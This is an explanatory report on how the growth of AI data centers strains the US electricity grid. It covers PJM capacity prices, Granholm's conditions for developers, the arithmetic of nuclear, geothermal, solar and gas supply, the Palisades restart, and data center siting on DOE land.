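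In April 2024, DOE also identified four kinds of danger from AI in the energy system, in *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). The AI can fail, for instance by misjudging a storm unlike any in its training data. Attackers can manipulate it, perhaps with false sensor readings, use their own AI to attack the grid, or tamper with the software before a utility installs it. The danger is small for a tool that only sorts application forms, since a person can check its work before anyone acts on it, and much greater for AI that controls equipment directly.

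### How data centers raise other people's bills

A household's bill can go up because of a data center it has no connection with. PJM's auctions for "capacity" show how.

PJM pays power plants to commit to being available when demand peaks in a future year. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, and every plant it accepts receives the price of the last one. Suppose 99 plants offer at $50 and PJM needs a hundredth, whose offer is $250. All 100 now get $250, so the total cost rises fivefold although demand rose by about 1%. Utilities and other suppliers pay that cost and pass it on to their customers, including those whose use has not changed.

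In July 2024 PJM announced that its capacity price had risen by 800%. Axios named rising demand as one factor. According to GridLab, prices have since set records in three auctions in a row, and the latest reached the cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day. At that price, a household that draws three kilowatts at peak demand would pay about a dollar a day for capacity if its supplier passed on the full cost.

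Data centers are only part of the explanation, because old coal plants are also closing and new plants are slow to connect. In a model GridLab commissioned, if developers had built just 10% of the wind, solar and battery projects waiting in PJM's queue, the price for 2026–27 would have fallen to $254 and customers in the region would have saved $3.5 billion. GridLab wants more of those projects built, so it had a reason to look for this effect, but its logic is sound because a shortage requires both rising demand and a lack of new supply. PJM expects demand to rise by up to 70 gigawatts by 2038, mostly because of data centers and other large customers.

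A utility that builds a substation for a data center normally recovers the money from its customers over decades, and state regulators decide how much each group pays. If the data center closes after five years, or never uses the power it asked for, other customers may have to pay the rest. Transmission was already the main reason for rising electricity costs in 2024, according to Dabbs's *Granholm* (2024).

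A large customer can also lower everyone else's rates if it uses spare capacity and pays its share, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Whether a data center does so depends on how much new equipment it needs and who pays for it. That varies by region, so a national average would be a poor guide to northern Virginia. Suhas Subramanyam, whose district there includes the world's best-known cluster of data centers, told a House hearing in April 2025 that their power needs were "creating a huge problem for our community", according to S&P Global.

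### Granholm's conditions and the federal pledge

On September 26, 2024, while still in office, Granholm urged AI companies to supply clean power for their own data centers. She warned that if "everyday citizens" had to pay the extra cost, there would be "no desire" to have data centers in the United States, according to Dabbs. Three days earlier, she had described the largest companies as "eager to bring their clean power with them", in Axios' *Granholm* (2024).

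Whether that protects other customers depends on where the power comes from. A company that pays for a new plant adds to the supply. If it buys the output of an existing plant, even a clean one, other customers have to get that power elsewhere, and in PJM that can push up the auction price.

By August 2026 her request had become a set of conditions. She promised Meyer five and then added a sixth:

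- The data center pays for the grid upgrades it needs, so that other customers do not.
- It brings its own clean energy.
- It makes a long-term commitment and pays a fee if it leaves early.
- It uses water responsibly.
- It is flexible about when it uses power.
- It signs a community benefits agreement, drawn up with local people, which might cover jobs or apprenticeships.

The exit fee deals with the abandoned substation. Flexibility may be the most useful of the six for PJM's customers, since capacity costs depend on peak demand. Granholm also suggested that data center companies could pay for batteries and solar panels in people's homes and then draw on them as a "virtual power plant". She said Voltus, a company, planned to bid 100 megawatts of such small resources into PJM's auction. That is about a tenth of a large reactor's output, a small start compared with 70 gigawatts of new demand.

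Her successor, Chris Wright, agrees with some of this, though he does not share her insistence on clean power. An energy secretary can propose rules that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must consider, and in October 2025 Wright proposed one for large new electricity users. They would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades assigned to them, and those willing to cut their use on request would be connected faster.

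The Trump administration also has a Ratepayer Protection Pledge for technology companies. Meyer described it to Granholm as much like her own list, but with less emphasis on clean energy, or none. She welcomed it but called such promises "table stakes", the least a company should offer, and wanted the federal government to require them. She has a point, because state regulators still decide how to divide a utility's costs, whatever a company has signed. A company that pays for its own wires also still affects the capacity auction unless it brings new supply or uses less power at the peak.

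Meyer asked whether developers would take their projects to Texas instead. Granholm replied that local governments in both Republican and Democratic states had passed more than 100 moratoria on data centers, so communities everywhere had leverage. A developer that refused one town's terms might face the same terms in the next town, or might find a town that badly needed the tax revenue and asked for much less.

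## Where the power and the land would come from

Granholm wanted data center companies to bring their own clean power, which would still require new plants. Her main evidence that the country could build them was how much it was already building. In October 2024, she told the NVIDIA conference that the United States would add 30 Hoover Dams' worth of clean power that year, as Caulfield reported. Two months earlier, she had said that doubling the electricity supply by 2050 would take the equivalent of 300 Hoover Dams, according to Axios.

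### Thirty Hoover Dams

Hoover Dam's turbines produce 2,080 megawatts at full power, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Hoover Dam hydroelectric plant*, so 30 such dams would produce about 62 gigawatts and 300 about 624. Granholm had given roughly the smaller figure in September, without comparing it to dams, when she promised "60 gigawatts of clean power" in a Newsweek interview, Young's *U.S. Energy Secretary Highlights Nuclear Option for Climate Action* (2024).

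She was probably relying on a forecast. Early in 2024, the U.S. Energy Information Administration, DOE's statistical agency, expected developers to add 62.8 gigawatts of large plants of all kinds that year, 58% of it solar (*Solar and battery storage to make up 81% of new U.S. electric-generating*, 2024). They installed 48.6 gigawatts, according to the agency's later figures in CleanTechnica's *Solar & Battery Storage to Lead New U.S. Generating Capacity Additions* (2025). Batteries made up 10.3 gigawatts of that (Energy-Storage.news, *US deployed 11.9GW of BESS in 2024*, 2025), which leaves about 38 gigawatts of plants that generate electricity, or about 18 Hoover Dams. Rooftop solar, which the agency counts separately, would add a few more. Still, 2024 was the biggest year for new capacity since 2002.

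Three hundred Hoover Dams would not double the American electricity supply. Hoover Dam rarely runs at full power because the Colorado River does not carry enough water. It produces about 4.2 terawatt-hours in an average year, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Hoover Dam*, which is a capacity factor of 23%. Three hundred such dams would produce 1,260 terawatt-hours a year, less than a third of the roughly 4,000 that Americans already use. To double the supply, new plants with the same total capacity, 624 gigawatts, would have to run at 73% of full power on average. Reactors exceed that, but solar farms average about 24%, so doubling the supply with solar alone would take the capacity of about 900 Hoover Dams.

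The table applies the same arithmetic to a data center that draws a steady gigawatt, using rounded American averages.

| Source | Typical capacity factor | Capacity that produces as much as the data center uses in a year | Available on a windless night? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 92% | 1.1 GW | Yes |
| Geothermal | 70% | 1.4 GW | Yes |
| Efficient gas plant | 60%, higher if the owner chooses | 1.1–1.7 GW | Yes |
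| Onshore wind | 34% | 3 GW | No |
| Solar | 24% | 4 GW | No |
| Battery | Produces nothing | None is enough | Until it runs down |

Four gigawatts of solar would generate as much electricity in a year as the data center uses, but would still leave it without power every evening. Batteries can store some of the midday surplus for the night, though they lose part of it in charging and discharging. Typical systems run for four hours in California and two and a half in Texas, according to pv magazine USA (2025). A winter night lasts about 14 hours, so all the large batteries that developers installed in 2024 could together power two or three such data centers until morning. Comparing solar to Hoover Dam is flattering to solar because the dam's operators can hold water back and release it after dark.

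### Nuclear power, in speeches and in the budget

At the May 22, 2024 Senate hearing, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Granholm whether she thought the world could reach carbon neutrality by 2050 without nuclear energy playing a substantial role. "I do not," she answered, in the recording Forbes posted. Kennedy had begun by complaining that the administration had not emphasized money for nuclear energy. The budget she was defending gave his complaint some support, since it would have cut funding for DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy from $1,685 million to about $1,591 million, or roughly 6%.

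The office's budget was only part of the federal support. Granholm thanked the same senators for $2.7 billion, almost 30 times the proposed cut, to rebuild the domestic supply of uranium fuel. Russia supplied much of the enriched uranium that American reactors used, and Biden had just signed a ban on Russian imports. Several designs for small reactors also need a more highly enriched fuel that almost no one outside Russia sold. Money for fuel does not replace research on reactors, but some of the new designs would have had no fuel without it.

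Nine days later Granholm went to Georgia to celebrate the Vogtle plant, where Georgia Power and its partners had finished the first two American reactors built from scratch in a generation. In her *Remarks as Delivered by Secretary Jennifer M. Granholm on Startup of Vogtle* (2024), she said the country needed 200 more gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050: "Okay, two down, 198 to go!" At about 1.1 gigawatts each, that would take about 180 more reactors, or seven a year. Fortune (2024) reported her target as 98 more reactors, which would supply enough power only if each "reactor" were a pair like Vogtle's.

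Vogtle's two reactors cost nearly $35 billion. At that price, another 198 gigawatts would cost more than $3 trillion. Granholm answered that the first of a kind is always the most expensive, and that Vogtle had solved the design problems, created suppliers and trained thousands of workers. Her argument is reasonable, but the savings depend on someone ordering the next reactor before the workers and suppliers move on to other jobs. Fortune reported that the head of Georgia Power was not ready to order one. The White House (2024) had announced steps that week to reduce the risks of large nuclear projects, and Granholm offered federal loans and tax credits worth up to half the cost of a plant.

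She also suggested cheaper places to build. She told Reuters that about 30 existing nuclear sites already had a license or permit for more reactors, so a utility would not have to "go through the whole rigamarole again", according to World Nuclear News' *Granholm calls for tripling of US nuclear fleet*. That September, two DOE laboratories estimated that existing and recently retired nuclear plants had room for another 60 to 95 gigawatts, and coal plants for 128 to 174. These estimates account for suitable land and connections but not for customers.

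### Reactors for data centers

Technology companies looked like the customers that small reactors had lacked. They had promised to cut their emissions, they needed power at all hours, and they could pay more for it than a utility could easily charge households. In the spring of 2024, DOE was exploring whether companies could put small reactors on their data center campuses. Granholm told Axios that permits and costs were still obstacles, and that DOE was "trying to crack the code" on making small reactors cheap enough for utilities to take the risk. One of her ideas was for several companies to order the same model together, so that a manufacturer could spread its costs over many units.

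Restarting a closed reactor was quicker. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy more than 800 megawatts of power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation Energy had closed the reactor in 2019 and would restart it; the plant's other reactor partially melted down in 1979. Granholm cited the deal as an example at the NVIDIA conference, according to Washington Technology's *Energy Dept. eyes hyperscalers as future leaders in carbon-free energy adoption* (2024). Restarts add supply, but only a few of the country's closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

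### Palisades

DOE helped finance the restart of a nuclear plant in Michigan. Palisades, an 805-megawatt reactor on Lake Michigan, closed in May 2022. Its owner, Entergy, transferred it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it but then decided to reopen it. Granholm announced a federal loan guarantee of up to $1.52 billion in March 2024, and DOE completed the deal on September 30, according to USDA's *Biden-Harris Administration Bringing Back Clean Nuclear Energy* (2024).

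Holtec sold all of Palisades' output to two rural cooperatives, Wolverine Power and Hoosier Energy, before the loan closed, so the plant will help data centers only as any new supply on the regional grid does. Palisades is sometimes described as a power source for AI, and in June 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it would help power data centers while lowering people's bills, as Roth (2026) reported in *U.S. Energy Secretary ties Michigan nuclear power plant to data centers*.

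The Palisades restart has also taken longer than planned. Holtec meant to have the reactor running at the start of 2026, according to *Refueling paused at Palisades nuclear power plant* (Arney, 2026). Workers began loading fuel at the end of August, and one of the first assemblies tilted over after the crane released it. Holtec stopped the work and had a special machine built to retrieve the assembly. Wright visited in late October and said the plant might restart by the end of November, according to *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (Carmody and Smith, 2026).

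On November 30, 2026, Palisades was still not producing power. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor was in "cold shutdown", meaning its cooling water was below 200 degrees Fahrenheit and at normal air pressure. Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat the plant, start a chain reaction and connect to the grid. If the restart succeeds, which now looks likely, Palisades will be the first American reactor to return from decommissioning. But more than two years have passed since the loan, and companies often build data centers in less time, which is a poor sign for anyone hoping that nuclear power could keep up with them.

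### Geothermal power

Granholm was more excited about geothermal energy. Ordinary geothermal plants need hot water or steam close to the surface, which few places have. In an "enhanced" system, engineers drill into hot dry rock, crack it, pump water through the cracks and use the heat to drive a turbine. The drilling techniques come from the shale gas industry. If they work at reasonable cost, developers could build geothermal plants that run day and night in many more states.

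Granholm told the May 2024 hearing that technology companies were approaching geothermal developers such as Fervo because they wanted to pair data centers with "firm baseload power", and that DOE encouraged this. She thought the remaining barriers were mostly in the market. Senator Martin Heinrich, who was seeking $125 million for demonstration projects, quoted DOE's estimate that new geothermal methods could supply 90 gigawatts by 2050. At 70% of full power, that would be about 550 terawatt-hours a year, not far below the central forecast for all American data centers in 2030. But the geothermal estimate is for 20 years after that forecast. Fervo's first project to supply Google's data centers, in Nevada, produces 3.5 megawatts.

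### The case for firm power

Mark Mills, who runs the National Center for Energy Analytics, put the opposing case to the Senate energy committee the day before Granholm's hearing. In his *Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (2024), he argued that data centers need electricity around the clock, so talk of shutting conventional power plants was unrealistic. He did not expect efficient chips to solve the problem, since demand had kept rising while AI hardware became 100 times more efficient in about six years. He warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI as it had in aluminum, another power-intensive industry. The country led the world in aluminum production two decades earlier and now makes a few percent, while China makes 60%.

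Mills wanted "all options" and did not single out gas. The two senators who pressed Granholm hardest on the subject did not argue for gas either. Lisa Murkowski said that "baseload is where it counts" and asked for more geothermal energy and faster relicensing of hydroelectric dams, which takes ten years. Part of her problem was that the gas fields supplying southern Alaska are running down. John Hoeven of North Dakota defended coal, saying that three grid operators, including PJM, had warned that two new environmental rules would close too many plants. Granholm replied that regulators had already moved back the deadline for existing coal plants, and that projects in his state showed the plants could capture their carbon.

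Under Wright, DOE made much the same case as Hoeven. *Can the Grid Keep Up With AI?* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the department forecast that 104 gigawatts of plants would close by 2030 and that only 22 of the 209 gigawatts replacing them would be firm. DOE projected that this would raise the risk of blackouts a hundredfold. The forecast depends heavily on those plants closing. Wright has since used emergency orders to keep coal plants open, and says blackouts would cost far more than the orders do.

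### Solar in months, gas in years

In August 2026 Granholm argued that gas was the slow choice. She told Robinson Meyer that buyers were waiting years for turbines and might also need new pipelines, while a developer could get solar and batteries "within months, say, rather than years", according to the U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. She thought gas might end up as backup. Heinrich added that a rush into gas would raise its price for homes and factories that use it for heat.

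Granholm is right about large turbines and about how quickly solar can be built. But a solar farm finished in months may wait years for permission to connect to the grid, unless the data center takes its power directly. Solar farms also produce no power at night. A company that wants reliable power from solar and batteries alone has to build far more of both than it needs on an average day, to get through a week of winter cloud. It needs much less with gas as backup, so her concession on backup may be the most practical part of her argument.

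Gas was already the largest source of electricity for American data centers. The International Energy Agency estimated in early 2025 that it supplied more than 40%, with renewables at about 24%, nuclear about 20% and coal about 15%. These shares mostly reflect the grids that data centers draw from. Gas has a larger share among the plants that companies have arranged specifically for AI. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI brought truck-mounted gas turbines to its Memphis data center because it did not want to wait for a full grid connection. Small turbines like these are easier to get than large ones, which weakens Granholm's point about delay. In 2025 Louisiana's regulators approved three new gas plants, with a combined capacity of more than two gigawatts, largely to serve Meta.

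Solar and batteries still make up most of what developers add across the whole grid. Granholm said President Trump had unintentionally caused part of the recent growth, because his 2025 tax law set an end date for solar and wind credits and developers hurried to build before it. Developers would presumably have built some of those projects later anyway, so the pace may drop.

### Advice from her own board

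Granholm asked the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, how to power AI, and it reported in July 2024. Developers were asking utilities for connections of 300 to 1,000 megawatts with one to three years' notice, which is faster than most utilities can build. The board advised DOE to bring utilities and data center companies together to discuss the bottlenecks. It also advised DOE to quickly assess what new kinds of generation and storage would cost and whether manufacturers could supply them, and to set up a place at its laboratories to test ways of training AI with less energy.

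A utility can connect a data center sooner, and with fewer new plants, if the center can pause some of its work when demand peaks or move it to another region. Training a model is easier to pause than answering users' questions, though the owner loses money whenever expensive chips sit idle. The board's most useful advice was that DOE work out which kinds of flexibility were possible and what payments or rules would make them worthwhile. Granholm later made flexibility one of her own conditions for data centers.

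### The order of January 14, 2025

DOE also owns large former weapons sites, many with strong grid connections, and under Granholm it was already offering parts of them for clean power. She told senators in May 2024 that Hanford, in Washington State, had great potential for solar, but the committee's chair, Patty Murray, said people living nearby had concerns.

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to put AI data centers on such land. It worked as follows:

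1. **Choosing sites.** DOE and the Defense Department would each look for at least three suitable sites by February 28, 2025, favoring places near strong transmission lines.
2. **Leasing.** They would invite companies to compete for leases by March 31 and announce the winners by June 30. The companies would own and pay for the data centers.
3. **Clean power.** Each company would have to arrange enough new clean generation to match its use hour by hour, from plants that could actually deliver power to the site.
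4. **Costs.** The company would pay for its own grid upgrades as well as the lease, so that other customers' bills did not rise.
5. **Security.** It would have to protect its buildings, computers and models from theft and sabotage, and help the government assess the models' national security risks.
6. **Construction.** Agencies would aim to finish the permits in 2025, so that building could start by January 1, 2026 and the data centers could run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

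The third and fourth steps turned what Granholm had been asking of companies into conditions of a lease. Matching power by the hour is much stricter than the usual corporate promise, which lets a company buy a year's worth of solar power and still run on gas at night. It is also hard to combine with the sixth step, because nobody could build a new reactor by 2027 and enhanced geothermal plants were just leaving the pilot stage. Companies would have needed many solar panels, wind turbines and batteries in under three years, so the government would probably have had to relax either the deadline or the clean-power rule.

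### What the next administration built

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day but left this later one in place for six months. In April 2025 DOE named 16 possible sites and kept the goal of having data centers running by the end of 2027. On July 23 Trump replaced the later order with his own, which kept the use of federal land and faster permits but dropped the requirement to use clean power. The next day DOE chose Paducah in Kentucky, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Idaho National Laboratory.

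Of the four sites with detailed plans, Paducah is the furthest along. It has large transmission lines because it was once a uranium enrichment plant, which used a lot of electricity. In July 2026 DOE announced that the investment firm Brookfield would build a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus there. NextEra Energy will build two gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Private investors are to pay the whole cost, more than $100 billion. The plan would meet some of Granholm's conditions, since the campus would have its own power supply and should have some left over for the grid, but it would have failed the hourly clean-power test in Biden's order. DOE expects construction to finish in 2031, four years after Biden's target, and Kentucky's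 utility regulators still have to approve the power contract.

The Paducah plan copies one at Portsmouth, Ohio, another former enrichment plant, which was not among the four sites. Wright cited Portsmouth as a model when Representative Marcy Kaptur of Ohio urged him to steer data centers toward old industrial land and away from farms, according to the American Public Power Association. Granholm had made the same point in 2024 about closed coal plants, whose power lines make them attractive to developers.

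At Savannah River, the NNSA chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center. The data center would run on gas at first and move to advanced nuclear power later, with about two gigawatts of generation on the site. In October, Lyons-Burt counted named partners at only two of the four sites. Oak Ridge and Idaho, which have DOE's main nuclear energy laboratories, still had none.
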